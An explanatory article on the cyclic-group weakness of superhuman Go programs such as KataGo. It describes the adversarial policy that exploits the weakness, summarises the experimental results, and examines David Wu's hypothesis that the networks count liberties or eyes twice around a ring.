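# Why superhuman Go networks misjudge cyclic groups

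## Groups, liberties and how Go networks learn

Go is a board game for two players. Its strongest players today are computer programs built around neural networks, which learn mostly by playing against themselves and play well above the best human professionals. But when a program's stones form a large closed ring and the opponent surrounds it, the program tends to rate the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues exposed this weakness in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by training a second program to exploit it. They judged that in a typical game, even a person who had played for a few months might have found a move that saved the ring.

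Their target was KataGo, the strongest Go program then open to the public. The same attack works on at least five others, and in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) think a shared cause is more likely than a separate one for each program. Understanding what that cause might be requires knowing a few rules of Go and how the networks process a board.

### Stones, liberties and eyes

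Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty point of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Once placed, a stone stays where it is unless it is captured and removed. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

Stones of the same colour are connected if they are on neighbouring points along the lines, not diagonally. A set of connected stones is a group, though players also use the word for stones that the opponent can no longer separate. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. In the open, a lone stone has four liberties and a straight row of three stones has eight. Three stones in an L have only seven, because the empty point inside the corner touches two of them but counts once. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board.

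An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a group has a single one-point eye, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently alive, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played into either one has no liberties and captures nothing, so the move is illegal or pointless. Players call a group dead when it can no longer avoid capture, even if its stones are still on the board.

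Many fights come down to a race. Suppose a black group and a white group are adjacent, each cut off from other stones of its color and without room for two eyes. Each player fills the liberties of the other's group, and whoever finishes first captures it. In the simplest case, if both groups have four liberties, the player who moves first wins. If one has five and the other four, the group with five wins whoever moves first. Because one liberty can decide the race, a player who thinks a group has more liberties than it does may fail to defend it when it needs a move.

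### Rings, branches and small loops

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a large ring around other stones. For example, black stones might fill all sixteen border points of a five-by-five square in the middle of the board, with a few white stones inside. Starting from any black stone, one can move from neighbour to neighbour and return to it after sixteen steps without turning back.

If a white stone replaces one black stone in the middle of a side, the other fifteen still form a single group, but with a gap. The group is now tree-shaped, meaning that only one route connects any two stones and every walk outward reaches a dead end. Adding side branches would not change this. Nearly all large groups in ordinary games have this shape, if small clumps of stones within them are ignored.

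The eight stones around a one-point eye also form a loop, but it fits inside a three-by-three square, and such loops turn up constantly. The networks make their errors on large loops. David Wu, who created KataGo and posts as lightvector, reports in *Ars Technica article about go* that the networks handle the small ones without trouble.

Large rings can also be an exception to the usual rule about eyes. An enclosed point is a "false" eye if the stones on either side of it have no other connection, because the opponent can threaten one side and force the owner to fill the point. On a ring, the two sides may connect the long way round, and then the false eye can work as a real one. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon. A network therefore could not rely on a crude rule that surrounded rings are dead, because some are safe and telling which requires an accurate count.

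In the cyclic attack, the opponent has a small group inside the ring and a loose net around the ring. The ring's owner can usually escape by capturing the small group first. Tseng and colleagues call this trivial for a human, since the stones inside have few liberties and the opponent has no way to defend them.

### How the programs choose a move

The programs in question follow the design of AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in 2018. Three of them recur in the research:

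- KataGo is Wu's open-source program, first released in 2019, and most of the experiments use it.
- Leela Zero is an open-source program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto on the same basic plan.
- ELF OpenGo is an open reimplementation of AlphaZero that won all twenty of its games against four top-30 professionals.

Each program contains a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for every possible next move. The value head estimates how likely the player is to win. Both heads use the same stack of layers, often called the backbone, so an error there can affect both.

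On top of the network sits a tree search. The program starts from the current position and repeatedly walks down a tree of possible continuations, adding one new position each time and having the network evaluate it. At a position $x$ where it is the program's own turn, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

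Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far from $c$ onward, and $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move leading to $c$. $S$ counts the positions examined at and below a given point in the tree, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have had good value estimates so far. The second favours moves that the policy head rates as probable but the search has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the second term from the first and picks the move with the lowest result. When the budget runs out, the program generally plays the move it has explored most.

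The search budget is measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before it moves. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from the policy head. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's best network of mid-2022 plays like a weak professional at one visit and surpasses the best humans at around 128.

Search can correct a network's mistakes, but it relies on the network throughout. If the value head rates a doomed group as safe, the averages stay wrong until enough branches reach the capture. If the policy head gives the saving move almost no probability, the second term does little to steer the search towards it.

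### Learning from self-play

The network starts untrained and learns from games that the program plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy head to match the result of the tree search, which is usually a better guide to the next move than the network alone, and adjusts the value head to predict which player went on to win. The improved network then plays the next batch of games. KataGo's mid-2022 network was trained on about 57 million self-play games.

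KataGo adds to this recipe by also training its network to predict which player will own each point of the board, which gives more detailed feedback than a win or loss alone. The network's inputs include some hand-coded facts, including liberty counts, which Wu added because Go programs occasionally failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured. But the training procedure doesn't define a living group or prescribe a method for recognising one. The network learns whatever internal calculation predicts results well in the positions that self-play produces.

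### Convolution and attention

Until recently, almost all strong Go programs used convolutional networks. These networks store a list of numbers for each point on the board, with 256 numbers per point in KataGo's mid-2022 network. A 3×3 convolution computes a new list for each point from the old lists of that point and the eight points around it. Each layer applies the same formula at every point, and training adjusts each layer's formula separately.

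Information therefore moves at most one point per convolution, so a fact about one stone must pass through ten convolutions to affect the numbers at a stone ten points away. Wu, in a 2023 comment under the post *Go has been un-solved*, compared this to a game of telephone. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, describes how information about a point tends to stay at that point while successive layers refine it. KataGo also uses global pooling, which gives every point the same summary figures for the whole board. Those figures are coarse, so the details of how a particular group runs across the board still have to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

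A vision transformer instead cuts the board into patches and gives each patch a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention uses these lists to compute a weight for each pair of patches, and each patch then takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. Because the design doesn't limit patches to information from their neighbours, the network has to learn during training which patches matter to which. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program of this kind to test whether convolution caused the weakness. KataGo has since released a transformer-based network too, which was out by August 2026 according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei.

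### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues found the weakness using a variation on self-play in which a much smaller network, the adversary, repeatedly played a KataGo network, the victim, that was frozen so it could no longer learn. The adversary started from random settings and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, which required running that network but not seeing its internal weights. Because the adversary would learn little from losing every game, they started it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved it on to stronger versions and later to more visits as its win rate rose. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. They blocked that strategy and trained again, and after about a million games they had the original cyclic adversary, which beat KataGo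 in the great majority of games even at superhuman settings. This adversary is otherwise a poor Go player and lost to one of the researchers, a novice.

### The candidate explanations

Wu's hypothesis is that superhuman Go networks misjudge cyclic groups because of double counting. Partial counts of liberties or eyes pass along the stones of a group and, on a ring, come back round and are added to the total again. Another commenter under *Go has been un-solved* suggested that the area a convolutional network can take in grows too slowly from layer to layer for it to register a large ring. Wu combines his hypothesis with a further explanation, that self-play almost never produces such rings, so training gives the network little reward for learning to judge them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the fault may come from self-play training, or from deep learning generally, and would then appear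 whatever the architecture.

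## What the networks get wrong about cyclic groups

### A lost game

Wang and colleagues reproduce a game that shows how the cyclic attack usually goes, analysed by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the research team. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. The adversary played White with 600 visits per move.

White's opening moves were poor, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. Pelrine thinks a strong human in Black's place would have had a large advantage too. At move 20, White began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board, which players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere, White mostly played close to the edges and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects this helped White later. KataGo often doesn't answer single enemy stones in an area where it is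 already strong, so White could add stones there without losing much.

White began using its "dead" stones at move 74. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left as they connected into a ring. Black's last chance to save the ring came at move 189, when one straightforward move would have done so and kept a huge lead, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game lasted another 109 moves and White won by 83.5 points, according to *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website.

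### How often the attack works

The game above comes from a slightly earlier version of the adversary. The finished version, still using 600 visits, had these results against KataGo's best network of mid-2022:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. Still, KataGo lost most of its games even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

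The novice who beat the adversary was Tony Wang, the paper's first author. *Human games* gives his margins as 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict his moves, which may have put it at a disadvantage against a beginner, but the researchers doubt that a better model of Wang would have changed the result. They also let the public play the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's rank (kyu numbers fall as players improve). The adversary beats KataGo almost every time but loses to people KataGo would easily beat, so its win rates against KataGo reflect a specific fault in KataGo.

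Even the games that KataGo won are weak evidence that it recognised the danger. Pelrine examined ten of them, played at 1,600 visits. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but played badly and let it escape. In the other six, KataGo freed the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group, but a player simply tidying up a won game might have made the same moves.

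### The estimate before the capture

In a typical loss, the value head estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the cyclic group. By then, the group has usually been impossible to save for several moves.

In some games the estimate swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* follows one at 4,096 visits, in which the adversary captured the ring at move 273:

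| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and have to play elsewhere in between. A ko can decide whether a group lives, so some movement in the estimate is reasonable. But the adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident throughout, while KataGo's went from a near-certain win to a near-certain loss and back. This seems to reflect whether KataGo's search reached the capture, more than any judgement about the ring.

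### Breaking the ring

The games don't show which feature of the position causes the error. The doomed group is a ring, but it is also very large and surrounded, it has enemy stones inside it, and its survival often depends on a race to fill liberties. To test whether the ring shape was responsible, Wang and colleagues edited positions to break the ring while changing almost nothing else.

The first pair of positions was built by hand. One contains a dead cyclic group. The other swaps the colours of two neighbouring stones, which breaks the ring but doesn't change the score, any group's liberties, which groups are alive or what the best next moves are. A player who understood the position would judge both boards alike, but many versions of KataGo evaluated them very differently.

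The second pair comes from a real game between Pelrine and KataGo. The ring is again dead, and changing the colour of one stone breaks it. This shifts the score by at most one point and doesn't change who is winning, the liberties, the safety of the stones or the best moves. KataGo's evaluation again changed dramatically.

In the third pair, based on one of the adversary's games, the cyclic group is alive. The researchers moved one stone by a single point, so that the ring was complete in one position and one stone short in the other. For this pair they report a fainter difference in the network's internal activity than for the other two, and no change in the predicted winner. We would expect this if the network overestimates the safety of rings, because this group really is safe and overestimating its safety needn't change which player KataGo predicts will win.

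Wang and colleagues report only two positions where the evaluation changed, and they don't give the size of the change. Wu reports the same effect across many positions in which the adversary had fooled KataGo. When he edited the board to break the ring, the error went away. He illustrates this with three cases. In case A, a group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself. In cases B and C, a group also surrounds an enemy group, but its stones don't form a closed loop. KataGo consistently misjudges positions like A but has no trouble with B and C.

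A group can surround stones without closing the loop if it has a crosscut at one point. In a crosscut, two black stones and two white stones fill a two-by-two square, with each colour on its own diagonal, so neither pair is connected. The loop is open at the crosscut, but the stones inside still can't get out through it.

Wu's cases count against another explanation, which a poster raised in the Online Go Server forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One*. In this explanation, KataGo mistakes the inside of the ring for an eye and overlooks the strong enemy group living there. Wu, posting as hexahedron, replies that B and C should then cause trouble too, since they can have equally strong groups inside. He also found that it doesn't matter whether most of the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside. Posting as lightvector, he rules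 out capturing races and ko as the cause, though both can be hard for Go programs.

Small loops cause no trouble, however. Another poster in the thread suggested that the error appears only when the loop has many enemy stones both inside and outside it, or perhaps just when the loop is big. The edited positions don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Which way the error goes

According to Wu, KataGo rates a cyclic group as more alive than it is, whichever player owns it. It therefore fails to defend its own ring, and it should also miss chances to attack its opponent's. Another user posted an example of the second mistake in *Potential rank inflation*, where KataGo could have killed a large ring belonging to the adversary but began a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere. The example helps test Wu's explanation, because a program that only neglected its own defense while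 far ahead would not be expected to overrate its opponent's stones.

The error can occur even when the ring is incomplete. In the sample game, the black ring was still missing one stone at move 189, when KataGo passed up its last chance to save it. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats a ring like this as closed. That fits how Go works, because stones on either side of an empty point are often connected in practice, if the opponent can't profitably play between them. In the first two edited pairs, by contrast, an enemy stone sits in the gap and breaks the connection. An explanation therefore has to cover rings with gaps whose stones are still effectively connected. A gap may still make some difference, since the network's internal activity differed between the complete and incomplete rings of the third pair.

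The network also misjudges some large groups that aren't cyclic. About 40% of the way through its training, the adversary could already beat KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into forming a huge group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and single stones that KataGo could have captured, and then captured the whole group. Pelrine found that most of these groups were not rings, which complicates Wu's claim that the ring is what matters, at least when the network plays without search. But that version of the adversary won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It started to beat a searching opponent consistently only after it had switched to rings and learned to set traps that closed several moves later. The edited pairs also hold the number of liberties fixed, so a general difficulty with large groups short of liberties can't explain why KataGo's evaluation changes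 in those pairs.

### The same error in other programs

To test whether the weakness was specific to one KataGo network, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 rollouts, its equivalent of visits. At these settings both programs usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, so they were playing above the level of the best humans.

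The adversary's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5% are weak evidence that the other programs mostly escape the error, because its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, not those of the program it faced. An experienced Go player who commented under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* adds that building a ring takes a long sequence of moves, and the adversary had learned which ones KataGo would choose. Another program with the same blind spot may choose a different move among several that look equally good, and so spoil the trap by accident. The commenter also noticed that the adversary often blundered after reaching a winning position, because KataGo had never punished those blunders. This player thinks all the current neural-network programs make the same massive errors once the final position is on the board.

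Wu checked this directly by giving test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reimplementation of AlphaZero, and looking at the outputs of their policy and value heads. All three badly misjudged cyclic groups, just as KataGo did. This check avoids the main difficulty with the win rates, since nobody has to steer the program into forming a ring first. Wu had seen ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero struggle with cyclic groups a couple of years before the attack. Wang and colleagues didn't know of the problem until their adversary found it, so the two discoveries were independent.

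Human players then showed that the attack doesn't depend on a memorised sequence of moves. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without computer help. He beat Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network than the one the adversary had trained against, both at 100,000 visits. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program then playing on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He even won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a top professional practically certain to beat anyone.

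Far weaker players can carry out the attack too. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan mentions a successful attack by a 5 kyu player, a middling amateur. Others have reproduced the attack against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, and *Vision transformer* notes that every program on the list uses a convolutional network. Convolution is therefore an obvious candidate for the cause, but Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also share KataGo's general method of learning from self-play, so their shared weakness can't show whether convolution or self-play is responsible.

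### What search can and cannot fix

KataGo loses less often when it searches more, but a lower loss rate doesn't prove that it judges rings better. A program with more search plays differently from the start and may form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested fixed positions. Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo preferred a correct move in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000.

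So search helps, though it can take a surprising amount. In another position, the adversary would capture the ring only three moves after the decisive mistake. KataGo still chose a losing move with one million visits and needed 2.5 million to find a good one.

The adversary also adapted to deeper search. Pelrine compared 25 of its wins against opponents with little search to 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in the first set and 8.4 moves after it in the second, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat in time.

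Even huge searches can fail because the network may underrate several necessary moves in a row, as Wu explains in *Potential rank inflation*. If it underrates only one, a few visits to that move are enough to show that it is good. On a cyclic group, the value head may still misjudge the position after the first move, so the search gives that line few further visits, and the second move is delayed in the same way. Wu thinks ten million visits might not be enough when this happens repeatedly.

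Wang and colleagues picked five games at random from those KataGo had lost at one million visits per move. In each, they went back to the last position where KataGo could still win and gave it one billion visits, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

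## Counting the same liberties or eyes twice around a loop

To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to estimate how many liberties and eyes the group has, and in a large group these can be far apart on the board. A person can look over the whole group and count each one once, but a convolutional network has to build up the total over many layers. Wu thinks the networks learn a way of doing this that works on almost every group in normal play but fails on large rings.

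### Passing a count along a group

Wu suggests that each layer uses some of the numbers it stores at every point to carry running totals of liberties, one for each direction of travel. He gives the example of a stone in a row, with an empty point to its north and enemy stones to its south. A total of 3 arrives from the east and a total of 1 from the west. The layer adds the stone's own liberty to each, then passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east. It passes nothing to the south because the stones there belong to the other player. The numbers at this one stone are enough to work out that the whole row has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 liberties.

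For stones numbered in order along a row, the rule for one direction is

$$m_i(t) = m_{i-1}(t-1) + \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and $m_i(t)$ is the total that passes from stone $i$ to the next stone at step $t$. Each stone's outgoing total is its incoming total plus its own liberties. The first stone in the row has no incoming total, so its outgoing total is just its own liberties. The same rule applies in the other direction. Adding the two incoming totals to a stone's own liberties gives an estimate of the whole group's liberties.

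Where a group branches, the total a stone sends along one branch is its own liberties plus the totals it received from the other branches. The total from the branch it is sending to is left out because otherwise two neighbouring stones would pass the same liberties back and forth.

On a tree-shaped group, this method gives the right answer at every stone. Each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route, and the estimate stops changing once the totals from the farthest ends have arrived. The one complication is an empty point that touches two stones. In the L of three stones described earlier, the stones have two, three and three liberties, which add up to eight, but the group has only seven because two of the stones share one. Since the shared point is right next to both stones, a layer can detect the overlap and subtract one.

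### The same rule on a ring

A ring has no first stone, so the count has no place to start or finish. The table uses the sixteen-stone ring from earlier, with its stones numbered clockwise and three liberties, next to stones 3, 8 and 13. All the totals start at zero. The table shows the estimate at stone 1 if every layer follows the rule exactly. Its figures illustrate the arithmetic and were not measured in a real network.

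| Steps | Clockwise total | Anticlockwise total | Estimate on the ring | Estimate with the ring broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 32 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3 |

After eight steps the estimate is correct, and the two totals have met on the far side of the ring. After that, each total adds liberties that the other already includes. After 16 steps, both have gone round the ring once and each is 3. After 32 steps, they have gone round twice and each is 6. In the last column, a white stone replaces stone 10, which has no liberties of its own. The totals now stop at the gap, and the estimate stays at 3 however many steps follow.

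An error of this size can easily reverse the result of a race. If the white group racing against this ring has five liberties, Black is behind and needs to act. A network that estimates six or twelve liberties for the ring would treat the race as won and play elsewhere.

A real network is unlikely to follow such a tidy rule. It has a fixed number of layers, so the counting has to stop. Training also adjusts each layer separately, so some layers might add more to the totals than others. In a forum post, lightvector gives a looser version, which he calls an oversimplification. The network starts anywhere on the group and counts eyes or liberties in every direction until it reaches the ends, which never happens on a large ring. It rates the group as safe if it finds two eyes, plenty of liberties, or just more than the neighbouring groups have.

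To avoid counting twice, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring a total had already covered. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn, and he thinks large rings are too rare in self-play for training to favor it. He also points out that an inflated count often does no harm, because many rings really are alive.

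The same repeated counting occurs in belief propagation, a method Pearl published in 1988 for calculating probabilities. It represents a problem as a graph, for example of diseases and symptoms, and related points on the graph exchange messages about how likely each possibility is. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that the method is exact if the graph has no loops. On a loop, messages return to where they started, and the method counts the same information several times. Like the branching rule above, ordinary belief propagation stops a message from going straight back to its sender, but messages can still return through longer loops.

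Belief propagation resembles a convolutional network fairly closely. In the version that *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013) tested, all points update at once, using their neighbours' messages from the previous round. But belief propagation repeats one fixed rule, while each layer of a Go network learns its own. The comparison makes it plausible that passing totals between neighbours would fail on rings, but it doesn't show that KataGo does this. It also suggests that the problem is fixable with an added correction. *Circular Belief Propagation* corrects for the false agreement that loops create between messages and reports much better results on graphs with loops.

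### Two versions of "number of liberties"

One commenter on Wu's hypothesis asks why a network would learn the faulty method when the correct concept seems so simple. The commenter describes the correct concept as the set of distinct empty points next to the group, whose size is the true number of liberties. The faulty method instead starts with the empty points next to one stone, adds the same sum for each neighbouring stone of the same colour, and continues outward without turning back, with a deduction where the group touches an empty point from several sides.

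The set and the sum agree on tree-shaped groups. They differ on large rings, which are so rare in ordinary games that a network gets almost no training signal favoring one over the other. Small differences in how easy they are to learn could then determine which one the network uses. The set is the more elegant definition, but the sum takes less memory to compute. Similarly, code that explores a graph is shorter if it doesn't record which places it has already visited, but it works on trees and fails on loops. With such a record, the sum would always equal the size of the set.

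Keeping that record is awkward for a network that works point by point. The most obvious scheme would store 361 numbers at every point, one for each point on the board, to mark which points the count already includes. KataGo's mid-2022 network has only 256 numbers per point for everything it calculates. A network might well learn a more compact scheme, but only if training favored it.

The comment presents all this as a guess, with no direct evidence that KataGo learned the sum, but it shows how a program could play superbly for millions of games with a slightly wrong concept. A commenter under *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* notes that human players rely on a kind of theorem. For example, they know that a group with 23 liberties wins a race against one with 22 without reading out all the moves. The commenter suspects that strong programs may not have learned these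 theorems and may just be good at playing as if they had. If Wu is right, the problem could be narrower, because the network may have learned that the group with more liberties wins but be applying this rule to a wrong liberty count.

### Eyes may matter more than liberties

Wu later advised researchers studying Leela Zero's network to look at eyes before liberties. In his own tests, the networks seemed to make exactly the same mistake with eyes, and he expected that version to be much easier to study.

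A network probably doesn't count liberties literally. Expert players care about "fighting liberties", roughly the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent can't safely play on the other one without first making a connecting move nearby, the capture takes three moves, and the group has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group the group is racing against, and a ko can make it something other than a whole number. A researcher looking inside a network for a plain liberty count might therefore not find one, even if the network does overcount on cyclic groups.

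Eyes are simpler than liberties because only the difference between none, one and two usually matters. Counting eyes twice should also have a different effect from counting liberties twice. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them. A network that counts one eye twice should therefore rate the group as safe regardless of the rest of the position. In the sixteen-stone ring, a single eye would be enough to cause this error, because by step sixteen its count would have reached every stone from both directions and the estimate would be at least two everywhere.

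Extra liberties don't guarantee safety in the same way. If a group has no eyes and all the groups around it have two, it will die however many liberties it has. A network that overcounts liberties might still evaluate such a group correctly, so Wu expects the effect to vary with the position.

The eye version therefore fits KataGo's extreme confidence better. An estimate that stays above 99% until just before the capture seems more consistent with treating the ring as unable to die than with treating it as a few moves ahead in a race. But the eye version also has a gap, because some cyclic groups have no eye, and counting zero eyes twice still gives zero. Wu speaks of a "partial eye count" going round the ring, which could include places where an eye might form. If it doesn't, the error on an eyeless ring would have to come from liberties.

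### How well the hypothesis fits the edited positions

If the hypothesis is right, breaking the ring without changing its liberties should remove the error, and in the edited positions it does. The hypothesis also explains why the networks overestimate the group's safety, since going around the ring again can only increase the count. Failing to notice the ring wouldn't by itself explain this. The rule counts liberties the same way on both sides of the ring, so the error shouldn't depend on whether most of them are outside it or shared with the group inside, and Wu found that it doesn't.

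The person who started the discussion thought Wu's idea couldn't fully explain the failures, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. They had no more precise theory, however. Wu replied that this observation supported his idea. If KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring, and consistently fails when there is one, then the ring must be what matters.

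Wu's reply answers that objection, since interior liberties can't be the cause if they are harmless elsewhere. But it shows only that the ring matters. If rings were difficult for the network for some reason other than double counting, the contrast would be the same.

Small loops are harder to explain with this hypothesis. If the networks followed the rule literally, they should do worse on small loops than on large ones, because a count gets round a small loop sooner. It would go twice round the eight stones of a one-point eye in sixteen steps. Even a solid two-by-two block of stones is a loop, and such blocks are very common. Wu answers that a few layers working together can recognise a small shape directly. Such shapes are also extremely common in training, and the network has to learn them anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes.

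This is reasonable, but it means the network must use at least two methods, one that gets small shapes right and another that adds up totals over longer distances. The hypothesis doesn't say how large a loop has to be before the first method stops working. Testing the network on rings of increasing size, each with the same number of liberties and eyes, would help to find out.

Rings with an empty point in them raise a different difficulty for the hypothesis. KataGo can misjudge a ring that is still one stone short, as in the sample game. But if counts pass only between touching stones, they should stop at the gap, just as they do at an enemy stone. The hypothesis can explain these cases if the network also passes counts between stones that the opponent can't realistically separate. This would fit Wu's view that the network tracks fighting liberties rather than literal ones, but it adds to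 the original idea, and the edited positions don't test it separately.

### KataGo already receives liberty counts

One objection to the liberty version is that KataGo's hand-coded inputs already include liberty counts. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, lists them alongside ladders (captures in which one player repeatedly threatens a group as it runs across the board) and areas certain to stay alive even if their owner passes every turn. In the sixteen-stone example, a network given the correct total from the start would not need to pass counts around the ring.

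The inputs seem to help with simpler errors. In an earlier forum discussion, Wu wrote that counting the liberties of large groups was hard for networks, and that Leela Zero, which doesn't receive liberty counts, had blind spots as a result. As far as he could tell, these blind spots disappeared entirely when a network did receive the counts. Yet KataGo receives them and still misjudges cyclic groups. If the error were only in counting literal liberties, the inputs would probably have removed most of it.

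This doesn't rule out double counting. The network may not use the correct count in its input, and a count of literal liberties doesn't give the number of fighting liberties or eyes. In the earlier example, the input gives two liberties, but the network still has to work out that capture takes three moves. If it does so by adding up information along the group, the same double counting can occur. The inputs therefore make double counting of literal liberties less likely, but not double counting of eyes.

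If literal liberties contribute to the error, Leela Zero should overrate rings by more than KataGo does. Wu reports that both networks misjudge rings badly, but he gives no figures to compare, and the networks differ in many other ways. The paper that introduced KataGo describes a version trained without the hand-coded inputs, but that experiment measured how quickly the network learned and didn't test cyclic groups. The inputs sped up learning noticeably but accounted for only a small part of KataGo's overall improvement.

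### Large groups that were not rings

Before it settled on rings, the original cyclic adversary for a time captured large groups that mostly weren't cyclic. To see how its strategy developed, Wang and colleagues sampled games at roughly ten points during its 545 million training steps. For each point, Pelrine looked at five games against each of four opponents: three KataGo networks from different times playing without search, and the latest of them playing with 4,096 visits.

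Early on, the adversary regularly beat only the oldest network, and Pelrine couldn't find a consistent strategy. The games suggested that this network misjudged liberties in many kinds of position. By about 220 million steps, the adversary was consistently beating the two newer networks with its attack on large groups. KataGo's final mistake was often to fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep it connected to another group, and it lost everything on the next move. By around 270 million steps, the adversary was mostly using rings.

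Double counting around a ring can't explain the captures of groups that weren't rings. One speculative explanation is that a network can also overrate a large group by giving it credit for capturing all the vulnerable enemy stones around it at once, even though a player can make only one move per turn.

In the earlier attack, KataGo could usually save the group, or the important part of it, right up to the capture, so a little search was enough to expose the threat. Rings may have worked better against search partly because the group looked safe for longer. But Pelrine's sample was small, and the adversary changed its tactics in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the games how much of its later success came from the ring alone.

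One result from this stage suggests that win rates can mislead. The oldest network began to lose less often just as the newer ones were losing more. It was making more routine defensive moves when far ahead, and many of these happened to save the large group. Pelrine didn't think it was judging the positions any better.

Wu points to older cases in which Leela Zero failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. He takes them as a sign that networks learn many rules of thumb that almost always work, and he doesn't claim that they have a single counting procedure. On this view, the captures without rings and the cyclic attack exploited different sets of faulty rules. That fits all the games, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any other error could be attributed to another faulty rule.

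### How confident Wu is

In February 2023, Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation that convolution combined with a shortage of large rings in training causes the errors. He acknowledged that the details might be wrong and other effects might be involved. His estimate is therefore compatible with a network that misjudges rings without keeping anything like the running totals in the table.

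Finding those totals inside a network would be much stronger evidence. Haoxing Du, who studied Leela Zero's policy network, said in the same discussion that one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting and hadn't got very far. But she thought it probably wouldn't be hard to get a rough idea of why the cyclic attack works. If the eye version is right, some of the numbers the network stores along a ring with one eye should match those it stores along an ordinary group with two eyes, and should change when a single enemy stone breaks the ring.

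## What the network's activations show

The edited positions show how closing a ring changes KataGo's output, but not what happens inside the network. So Wang and colleagues also compared its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way from the board to its outputs. The KataGo network they attacked has 40 main layers after the input layer, and each layer has a list of 256 numbers for every point on the board. The numbers at the same place in every list form a channel, which can be pictured as a 19-by-19 map. In Leela Zero's network, for example, some channels mark where each player's stones are.

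### Comparing versions of the network

The researchers compared nine versions of KataGo's network from successive stages of its training: the one they had attacked, four older ones and four newer ones. The two newest had also trained on some cyclic positions. All nine evaluated the board without search, so any differences came from the networks themselves.

This comparison used a single position, the dead ring from Pelrine's game. At each layer, the researchers found the largest difference between a version's activations and those of the attacked network. They divided that difference by the attacked network's largest activation at the layer, because activations grow from layer to layer and the raw differences would tend to grow with them.

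The versions' activations differed little up to about layer 11. The newest version then began to diverge from the others, noticeably from about layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. When the researchers averaged each channel over the whole board before comparing the versions, both of those trained on cyclic positions separated from the rest after layer 21.

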